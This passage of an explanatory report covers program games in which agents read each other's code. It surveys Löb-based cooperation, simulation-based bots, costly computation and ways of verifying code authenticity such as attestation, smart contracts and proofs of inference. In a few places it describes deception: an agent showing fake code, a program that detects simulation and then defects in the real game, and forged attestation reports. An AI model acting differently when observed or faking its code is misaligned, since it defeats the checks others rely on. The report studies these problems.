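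DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional too. Each player submits a device with two parts. One part determines the player's action, and the other determines whether to disclose the player's private information to each of the other players. Both can depend on the devices the others submit. The country's device could admit inspectors only if the rival's device rules out the sneak attack and offers 0.75 to a strong country and 0.3 to a weak one. A strong country would then gain 0.05, a weak one would do as well as before, and the rival would average 0.55 instead of 0.5.

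Their theorem extends the commitment folk theorem to games with private information. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and that give every player, whatever their private information, at least what they could expect if the others punished them together. These include every efficient outcome that meets this minimum. The punished player must not know the others' private information, so the devices share it with one another but withhold it from anyone who submits the wrong device.

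The theorem has demanding conditions. Disclosures must be impossible to fake, and players must be able to reveal either exactly what they know or nothing. They must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible state of affairs is, and share a source of randomness they all trust. But the theorem drops a requirement from earlier work by Françoise Forges, that no player could gain by misreporting their private information. That requirement can make efficient outcomes impossible when a buyer and a seller bargain.

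DiGiovanni and Clifton also write a program that approximates these devices without requiring exact copies. To avoid endless mutual simulation, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which makes it slightly exploitable. If ε is 1%, an opponent can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

Visible code can also reveal too much, because an opponent who reads a program containing its owner's private information learns it without revealing any in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information separate from the strategy. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what their devices permit. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else.

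When players have private information, binding and visible commitments are not enough for an efficient outcome, because strong countries still go to war under those assumptions. Verifiable, conditional disclosure of that information would make an efficient outcome possible again, but the players would still have to agree on which one.

### Contracts that hurt someone else

Even when commitments lead to an efficient outcome, they can leave one player much worse off than having no commitments at all. Mathias Hall-Andersen and Nikolaj Schwartzbach model this in *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021). Before the game starts, a player may submit a contract that removes some of that player's own later options. If only one player has a contract, the model is equivalent to letting that player commit first. If two players submit contracts in turn, the first can make their actions depend on the second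 player's contract. The first player can then commit to a response to every action the second might take, as the farmer did by committing to return a neighbour's help.

The same kind of rule can be used to exploit people. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), Daji Landis and Schwartzbach consider several vendors selling popsicles to one buyer. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from controlling which transactions enter a blockchain and in what order.) Landis and Schwartzbach show that if the vendors can submit contracts in turn, followed by the buyer, the first vendor can charge the full amount a popsicle is worth to the buyer.

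A simplified version with two vendors shows how this could work. Suppose a popsicle costs nothing to make and is worth $3 to the buyer. Without contracts, the vendors undercut each other until the price is close to zero, and the buyer keeps nearly all of the $3. Now suppose the first vendor commits to charging $3 if the second vendor commits to staying out of the market, and to giving popsicles away otherwise. The second vendor can't earn anything either way, so staying out is a best reply. The buyer could commit to paying no more than $1, but the first vendor's contract can also rule out selling to any buyer who does this. The buyer then gains nothing by holding out, and pays $3.

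Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if contracts like these don't change its equilibrium outcomes. The popsicle game is not resilient in this sense. The term is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. Related papers include *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) and *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023).

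The popsicle game is consistent with the folk theorem, because the outcome is efficient and the buyer gets at least the 0 they could have had by walking away. But the buyer loses nearly $3 because other people can make binding commitments in full view. The game is therefore a counterexample to the claim that commitments settle dilemmas if "settling" means leaving everyone at least as well off as they were without commitments, but only a qualification if it means reaching an efficient outcome.

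## Can an agent tell from a program's code what it will do?

CliqueBot only checks whether its opponent's code matches its own. A program that cooperates with differently written partners has to predict what their code will do. No method can predict every program, but some methods work on many programs. Two programs that use such methods can cooperate even if their code differs, provided the code each receives is genuine.

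### What the halting problem rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A similar argument applies to predicting actions in a program game. Suppose a program, Predictor, always finishes and always correctly reports what one program will do against another. An opponent could then submit a program that uses a copy of Predictor to predict its own action, defects if Predictor reports that it will cooperate, and cooperates otherwise. Predictor would be wrong about this program, so Predictor cannot exist.

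Prediction can fail even for programs that always finish, as the contrary program does. It can also fail when programs have a time limit. If every program must answer within a million steps, a reader with more time than that can run the opponent and see what it does. But if a predictor needs only half the limit, a contrary program has time to run it and then do the opposite, so no such predictor is right about every program.

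Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Cooperates with CliqueBot" is one example. Properties of the text, such as whether the fifth character is an "a", are easy to check but reveal little about what the program will do. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

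Both theorems are about methods that must give a correct answer for every program. A method can still be right about many programs and answer "don't know" about the rest. A program whose only instruction is to cooperate is easy to predict. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so anyone can predict a program in it by running it. Much larger programs can also be analysed. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a realistic compiler for the C language, among the notable programs proved correct. An agent can therefore cooperate with opponents it can analyse and defect against the others, which gives programmers a reason to write code that is easy to analyse.

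### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines FairBot using Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can also support proofs about programs, because one can encode a program's text as a number and its steps as arithmetic.

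If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the program will cooperate, and defects against one that always defects, because no such proof exists.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof would apparently have to show that the other has a proof that the first cooperates, and so on without end, so it seems that no finite proof exists and both defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about a version of this case. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95% wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

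### How Löb's theorem removes the regress

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P", and read an arrow as "if … then". Löb's theorem states that if the axioms can prove

□P → P,

then they can prove P itself. One might expect trustworthy axioms to prove □P → P for every statement P, since it only means that whatever they prove is true. According to the theorem, they can do so only for statements they can prove anyway.

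Take two FairBots, possibly written in different languages. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The first program cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B. Both facts follow from the code, and the axioms can prove them.
2. A proof of "A and B" immediately yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
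3. So a proof of "A and B" would make both programs cooperate: □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

The proof that each FairBot is looking for therefore exists, and both programmers get 2.

Löb's own argument avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, much as CliqueBot's text does. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then C". Suppose Ψ had a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms could also prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ, this would give a proof of C. By step 3 above, a proof of C would make C true. We have shown that if Ψ is provable, then C. That statement is equivalent to Ψ, so we have proved Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and C follows. The argument takes a finite number of lines and doesn't require an endless series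 of proofs about proofs.

Mutual defection would also have been self-fulfilling, but FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists. To prove that two FairBots defect, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that it contains no proof that they cooperate. This would also prove that it is free of contradictions, because contradictory axioms prove everything, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that. Löb's theorem also explains why two RaifBots defect, since each looks for a proof that the other defects.

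Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use a similar argument. Suppose two companies inspect each other's rules and staff, and each finds that the other will cooperate once it is confident of cooperation in return. They could then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate, and the prediction would come true because both could read it. All the commitment would come from the companies' existing rules, since the statement would not be a contract and would add no means of enforcement.

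### Putting a limit on the search

No general method can determine whether a statement has a proof, so no one could run FairBot as defined above. In *Parametric Bounded Löb*, Critch (2016) showed that a practical version still works. It searches only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and its mirror image CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Other writers call them DupocBot and CupodBot.

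The limit k on proof length can change what a program does. If k is 10, CupodBot cooperates even with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that the program will defect. If k is a billion, CupodBot finds the proof and defects. For large enough k, two DupocBots cooperate with each other and two CupodBots defect against each other, just like the unlimited versions.

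This relies on a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the axioms can prove that, for all large k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then they can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided f(k) grows quickly enough compared with the logarithm of k. (The logarithm matters because a proof about k has to include k itself, which takes about log k digits to write.) For DupocBot, f(k) is k, which grows more than fast enough, so there is a finite proof of cooperation, which Critch calls "super-weird".

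This kind of cooperation is much less fragile than cooperation based on matching texts. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and search for proofs from different axioms, including some that contradict each other. According to Critch and colleagues, DupocBot cooperates with roughly any program that always cooperates with programs whose own cooperation is easy to verify. But DupocBot defects if it can't find a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it may defect against a cooperative program whose code is tangled.

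Like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so misses the chance to get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates and gets 3. To prove that the opponent defects, it needs Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic alone cannot show that no such proof exists.

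### When both searches fail

Critch and colleagues conjectured that if DupocBot meets CupodBot and both have the same limit, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The programs are mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions but doesn't guarantee it, because the proof system might not treat the two actions alike. For example, if the system encodes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a proof about one action might be longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

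*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles the question for a proof system that is symmetric by design. The system is Peano Arithmetic plus names for the two actions and an axiom that one name equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Swapping the names throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates when its opponent defects, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1, whatever the value of k.

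Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Their formalisation is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so nobody has to trust the agents.

CupodBot searched for a proof that DupocBot defects, and DupocBot searched for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Both statements were true, but neither program found its proof within k characters, however large k was. Each therefore took its default action, even though it had the other's complete code and a reliable way of reasoning about it.

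But a proof that a search fails can be longer than any proof the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program related to the contrary program. It searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects. Although the program is short, any proof that it defects must have more than k characters, or the program would have found it.

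For some pairs of programs, the outcome depends on an open problem in logic. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, its search fails, so it cooperates. If DupocBot can prove within its own limit of k characters that this search failed, it cooperates too, and both get 2. If the proof doesn't fit, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

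Nobody knows which of these happens. If DupocBot did find a proof, one could prove from the axioms, in about k characters, that they lead to no contradiction within about k characters. Logicians know that such a proof must have at least kᶜ characters for some positive number c, but they don't know whether about k characters are enough. Duclaux and colleagues also study how eight programs behave against one another and against copies of themselves. For large enough k, they prove the outcomes of 34 of the 36 pairings, and the other two depend on the same open problem.

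Predictions that seem obvious can also be wrong. One of the exercises that Critch and colleagues label "easy" involves a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues show that this program defects against one that always cooperates, and gets 3, although Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the program could prove that it defects, it could also prove the "if" statement, and would then defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the program can prove that it defects.

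### Simulating the opponent

An agent can also learn what a program will do by running it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses a random choice to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, a program called the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against the ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's action. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action.

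Suppose two such programs meet. The first program stops at once with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the second, which also stops at once with probability ε or else simulates the first, and so on. The probability of exactly n simulations is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ε,

so the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε at 1%, that is 99. The chain ends with probability 1. The last program in it cooperates and all the others copy that action, so both players always cooperate, however small ε is.

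A larger ε makes the chain shorter but also makes the program easier to exploit. Suppose the opponent submits a program that cooperates with probability p against the grounded program. The grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so the opponent's average payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

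If ε is below 2/3, this payoff increases with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2. If ε is above 2/3, the opponent does best by defecting, which gets it 3ε, more than 2. Two grounded programs are therefore in equilibrium if ε is positive and at most 2/3.

| ε | Average number of simulations | Payoff for always defecting | Grounded program's payoff against a defector |
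|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.67 |

In practice, the limit of 2/3 hardly matters because a programmer would choose a much smaller ε, mainly weighing computing time against the small loss to defectors. The calculation also assumes that a program can't detect when it is being simulated. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get 3.

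Simulation gets harder with more players. Cooper and colleagues explain that a program that simulates two opponents starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations each time it runs. If ε is 0.1, each level of simulation has, on average, 1.8 times as many simulations as the one before, and the tenth has more than 350.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent may not be enough. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, two of the three players can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves. The remaining player can punish either of them by taking 3 from one and giving it to the other. Suppose that player's program simulates one opponent, and that opponent keeps the 8. The program can't tell whether the opponent is being selfish or is retaliating against the other opponent for being selfish in a deeper simulation, so it can't determine whom to punish.

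Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The numbers determine how many levels of simulation to run, and each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, which makes it stop earlier. The programs can then simulate one another and still finish. With shared randomness, simulation can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax value.

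Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can. But Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The running Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

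Cooper and colleagues' simulating programs need to detect opponents that make private random choices, because these can cause problems. Rice's theorem also implies that no method can always determine whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers. The simulating programs therefore check whether the opponent reads those numbers at all, which is easy to observe while running it.

### Do different methods work together?

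Programmers who don't coordinate may choose different methods, so it matters whether a program that looks for proofs will cooperate with one that runs simulations. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines four programs: DupocBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Given one condition on PrudentBot, every pair of these programs cooperates and forms an equilibrium, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

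The grounded program either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot, so it cooperates whenever DupocBot does. A proof that the grounded program cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, and the grounded program would then cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, much as it does when DupocBot faces a copy of itself.

PrudentBot needs some tolerance, because the grounded program cooperates with probability ε even against a program that always defects. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept an opponent if it can prove that the opponent defects against such a program with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and the grounded program cooperate. But if ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects while the grounded program still cooperates 5% of the time, so PrudentBot averages 0.15 and the grounded program −0.05. Two well-meaning programmers can thus lose nearly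 all the gains from cooperation because one set a threshold slightly too strict for the other's program.

These results show that programs can cooperate even when they differ in method as well as in how their code is written, at least among four programs designed for the same simple game. They don't define robustness in general. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that researchers share an intuition that harmless changes shouldn't ruin cooperation, but usually don't formalise it. It isn't clear, for instance, how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. The grounded program, with ε at 1%, would cooperate with it about 95% of the time, while DupocBot would always defect because it could not prove that the opponent cooperates.

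### The cost of working it out

Even when a proof exists, it may take too long to find. As Critch and colleagues describe it, DupocBot tries every possible text in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10³⁴ texts of just 20 characters, and a useful proof would be far longer.

But DupocBot can search in a different order. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs first try the known proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they will finish in a fraction of a second. More generally, a programmer who wants to be trusted could supply the proof, so the other side only has to check it. Similarly, Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if AI systems that write proofs often produce nonsense, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid proof.

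Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, makes computing time part of the game. A player whose program runs for t steps has their payoff multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests 1 − 10⁻¹² as a realistic value. A billion steps would then cost 0.1% of the payoff, and a trillion steps would cost 63%. A player whose program never finishes gets nothing. (Payoffs can't be negative in this model, since delay would otherwise reduce a loss, so we would have to add 1 to each of the running payoffs.)

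Programmers can then use any programming language without a separate rule against endless loops. In Fortnow's equilibria, each program checks whether the other has the expected form. If not, it runs the other program and chooses the action that hurts the other programmer most. An opponent could trap this program in an endless simulation, but would get nothing for it. When δ is close enough to 1 and both players can get more than their floor, they can come very close to any individually rational payoffs, including ones that require a shared lottery.

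Even a tiny penalty for computing time can stop a player from reading its opponent's program if it has nothing to gain by doing so. In Fortnow's example, one player can get 1 by acting immediately and can never get more, so it won't spend even one step reading the program, and equilibria that depend on that reading disappear. A penalty for computing time can also make perfect play a mistake. In chess, searching every possible continuation would take so long that a player would do better to resign at once. Fortnow argues that a limited search followed by a rough judgement of the position is closer to what a sensible player would do, and to what people and computers actually do.

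### Ordinary code and neural networks

FairBot and similar programs are only a few lines long. Programs in everyday use are much harder to analyse, but AI has recently made it far easier to prove things about them. For example, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process that translates cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI systems complete the proofs.

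In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a much larger project with the verification firm Theorem. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden bugs in software"), Anthropic's model Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries will not crash under stated conditions. Claude turned existing tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, into exact specifications. It then wrote about 180 million lines of proof about the compiled machine code, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proof. The work also exposed errors that years of testing had missed, including one that appears only when an image decoder receives nearly 64 megabytes of data.

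Unlike a test, such a proof covers every input that meets its conditions. DupocBot needs the same kind of guarantee about cooperation instead of crashes. Anthropic stresses that its guarantees extend only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. The guarantees currently cover programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

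Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must also specify how a program should behave before anyone can prove that it behaves that way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this takes one line: given this opponent's text, the program outputs "cooperate". Specifying that a program will negotiate in good faith for a year would be much harder. An opponent proven to meet a poorly chosen specification might still do harm in a way that nobody thought to exclude.

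AI models can also read code without proving anything about it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known errors in which software broke a rule it was meant to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them from the source code alone. It found 20 when researchers told it which rule to check, and all 21 with a method based on informal proofs. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rules, although it may have remembered some from its training data. It found five of the nine errors that no model recognised from memory. Reading code is therefore much more reliable when the reader is told which rule to check. However, these errors were accidental, and a programmer who wanted to hide a defection could try to make it harder to find.

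Neural networks pose a different problem. The code that runs a large language model is fairly short and readable, but it mostly describes how to multiply and add billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Reading the code shows how the calculation works, but not what the answer will be. Cooper and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer simulation, since it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large network's output.

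The main obstacle here is the number of possible inputs, not the halting problem. A network that produces a single output from an input of limited size always finishes, so one could in principle check every input. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 fragments long, which is far too many to check. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal workings to find out how it reaches its outputs. This can provide evidence about its behaviour on untested inputs, but it doesn't prove what the network will do on all of them.

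Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The developers tested it on a model with 400 billion weights. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 word fragments takes about 17 seconds, but producing replies with proofs takes roughly 72 times as much computing as producing them without. The proof shows which model generated a reply, but it doesn't predict what that model will generate next.

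In a single play of a program game, though, a player only needs to know what the opponent will do with one input. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it on that input, repeatedly if its outputs are random. After 300 runs that all end in cooperation, they can be about 95% confident that the network defects less than 1% of the time on that input. Critch and colleagues show that near-certainty can be enough for proof-based programs too. One version of DupocBot cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. Two copies of it both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 98% if q is 0.99. But an agent that negotiates for weeks receives a long series of inputs that nobody can list in advance, so a few hundred trial runs reveal much less about what it will do.

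## How can an agent check that the code it was shown is the code that will run?

An agent can learn from running a copy of another agent's program hundreds of times only if the other agent will act through that same program. Authenticity is the property that the code shown is the code that will run. Tennenholtz's shared device guarantees authenticity, but two agents on separate machines need some other assurance.

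Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that advanced AIs could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until they understood each other's commitments. A reader asked in the comments how an AI could tell a true copy from a fake. One of the authors called this an important question and said they knew of no paper on open-source game theory, the study of programs that read each other, that really discusses how an agent could get enough evidence that it has the other's actual code. The author added that very capable AIs might solve the problem in ways people can't anticipate, but might also find new ways to deceive each other.

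### How shown code can mislead

Contributors to online discussions of program games have pointed out several ways a player could show an opponent the text of CliqueBot and still defect. The text may be false from the start, or the player may change the program before it acts. The genuine code may run unchanged while another copy or a successor acts instead, perhaps one that stays offline until a set date. The machine may also carry out the text in an unexpected way, for instance by treating "cooperate" as "defect". In every case, an honest CliqueBot on the other side cooperates and gets −1, while the deceiver gets 3.

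An imperfect check can prevent this. Suppose the check exposes a fake with probability c, and the honest program then defects. Faking brings 3(1 − c) on average and honesty brings 2, so faking brings less than honesty if c is above one third. In the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, contributor Max H similarly argues that the designers of an airport checkpoint don't have to be cleverer than every smuggler, as long as smuggling is hard enough relative to the gain.

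Another contributor objects that a smuggler only risks jail, while an agent that trusts the wrong program may be destroyed. Higher stakes do require better evidence. If an agent lost 198 instead of 1 by cooperating alone, it would need to be more than 99% sure of the other's code for cooperating to be better than mutual defection.

### Letting a third party run both programs

The players can give their programs to a third party. Like Tennenholtz's shared device, it runs the same texts that the programs read, and it then carries out the results. An AI can submit a small program to negotiate on its behalf instead of handing over its own code, and the third party can keep both players' programs secret and announce only the outcome.

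The players have to trust the third party to run the programs as it received them, to keep them secret and to favour neither side. It must also control the players' actions, since announcing a verdict doesn't stop anyone from defecting.

Several operators can share this role. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes schemes in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. One honest provider is enough to expose a false result, if the computation gives exactly the same result on every machine. But adding operators makes it harder to keep the programs secret, because each operator that sees them could leak them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, makes this argument about secrecy.

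### Attestation by trusted hardware

A player could instead sign its code digitally. A signature shows who signed the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that any machine is running it. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present a valid signed identity while running a compromised model.

Remote attestation adds a signature from the processor itself. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or TEE, that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how another party can check what is inside:

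1. When a program loads, the processor computes a hash of its code and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.
2. The other party sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the hash and the random number. Its signing key traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The other party checks the signature and the number, then compares the hash with the one it expected.

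Two programmers could each run CliqueBot in a TEE and exchange reports before either program acted. The hash covers machine code, so each programmer must also be able to compile the source code they were shown into exactly the same machine code. Similar arrangements already exist for AI agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which each agent's messages carry a fingerprint of its full software configuration, which other agents can check before working with it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets agents on Intel and AMD processors check each other.

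TEEs separate "who runs the chip" from "who secures the chip" (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The players no longer need to trust each other's administrators, but they must trust the manufacturer's design and its handling of the keys.

Such a report describes the program at launch. That is enough for CliqueBot, because its text fixes everything it will do. But an agent that takes new instructions from files or conversations may behave very differently a week later, even though its launch hash is the same. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes a system that also checks whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. Neither check rules out the agent's owner running a second program elsewhere.

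### What the 2025 attacks broke

Manufacturers designed TEEs to withstand an attacker with complete control of a machine's software, as Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains. In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that rely instead on physical access to a server. According to the Ritual employee's review, anyone with that access and about $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that sign attestation reports, then forge reports that passed the standard checks. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust level.

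The attacks broke two guarantees: that the contents of the protected area stay secret, and that a signed report describes a program really running there. Authenticity depends on the second. SC Media reports that TEE.fail also worked against AMD processors, that the stolen keys could undermine similar protections on Nvidia's AI chips, and that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. noze's review, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, reports that Nvidia's white paper also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. It adds that software updates cannot remove the weakness, which will last as long as the hardware does.

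This exclusion makes attestation useless between two players who each own their machine, because the person with the most to gain from a forged report has unlimited access to the processor that signs it. Attestation is still useful when the machine is somewhere the player cannot reach, such as a large data centre with guards and biometric locks, but the report then also has to show where the processor is.

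Later work tries to supply that missing fact. Intel has specified an endorsement in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it had not shipped when the review appeared. A project called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm that specific hardware is in a provider's possession. Every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. The review concludes that, in practice, users of the big cloud companies' TEEs are trusting the operator, which means they still rely on a third party.

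### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. These computers run each program and agree on the result, so nobody has to trust any single one of them (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

Suppose each player owns a digital token that is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other player. A player who hands over their token loses 1 and gives the other player 3, so this is the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout this report. The players could use a contract that accepts a token from each of them, swaps the tokens if both arrive by noon, and otherwise returns them. A player who deposits a token gains 2 if the other does too and 0 if not, so neither can end up cooperating alone.

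This contract deals with all the ways shown code can mislead. Its text is public, and nobody can change it unless the contract gives someone that power. The contract holds the tokens, so a hidden copy of a player cannot spend them. If a computer runs the contract wrongly, its result will not match the other computers' results. For assets on a blockchain, smart contracts come close to the simple, universal means of commitment that Schelling found to be missing. The players still have to trust that the contract has no errors and that enough of the network's operators are honest.

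Actions elsewhere are harder to control. A contract cannot stop a robber from confessing. It could hold a deposit worth more than 1 that the robber would forfeit by confessing, but somebody would have to enter into the contract whether the robber confessed. Programs called oracles supply outside information. Allen and colleagues stress that an oracle can guarantee only that data came from a particular source, not that it is true.

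Ordinary blockchains also don't keep programs secret, and having every computer on a network run a large AI model would be extremely wasteful. A contract can instead check evidence about a computation done elsewhere, but it is then only as reliable as that evidence. TEE.fail demonstrated this with a forged attestation report, which a contract on a test network accepted even though the contract ran exactly as written.

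### Proving which program produced an output

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output without relying on the hardware that ran it. For an AI model, the owner first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short fingerprint that prevents the owner from changing them later. The owner then runs the model on an agreed input and returns the output with a proof that it came from the committed weights. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check the proof, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing under standard cryptographic assumptions.

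Proving takes a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for. The table compares three systems. The figures for the oldest, zkLLM, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
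|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 word fragments | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, of which each word fragment uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 word fragments, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

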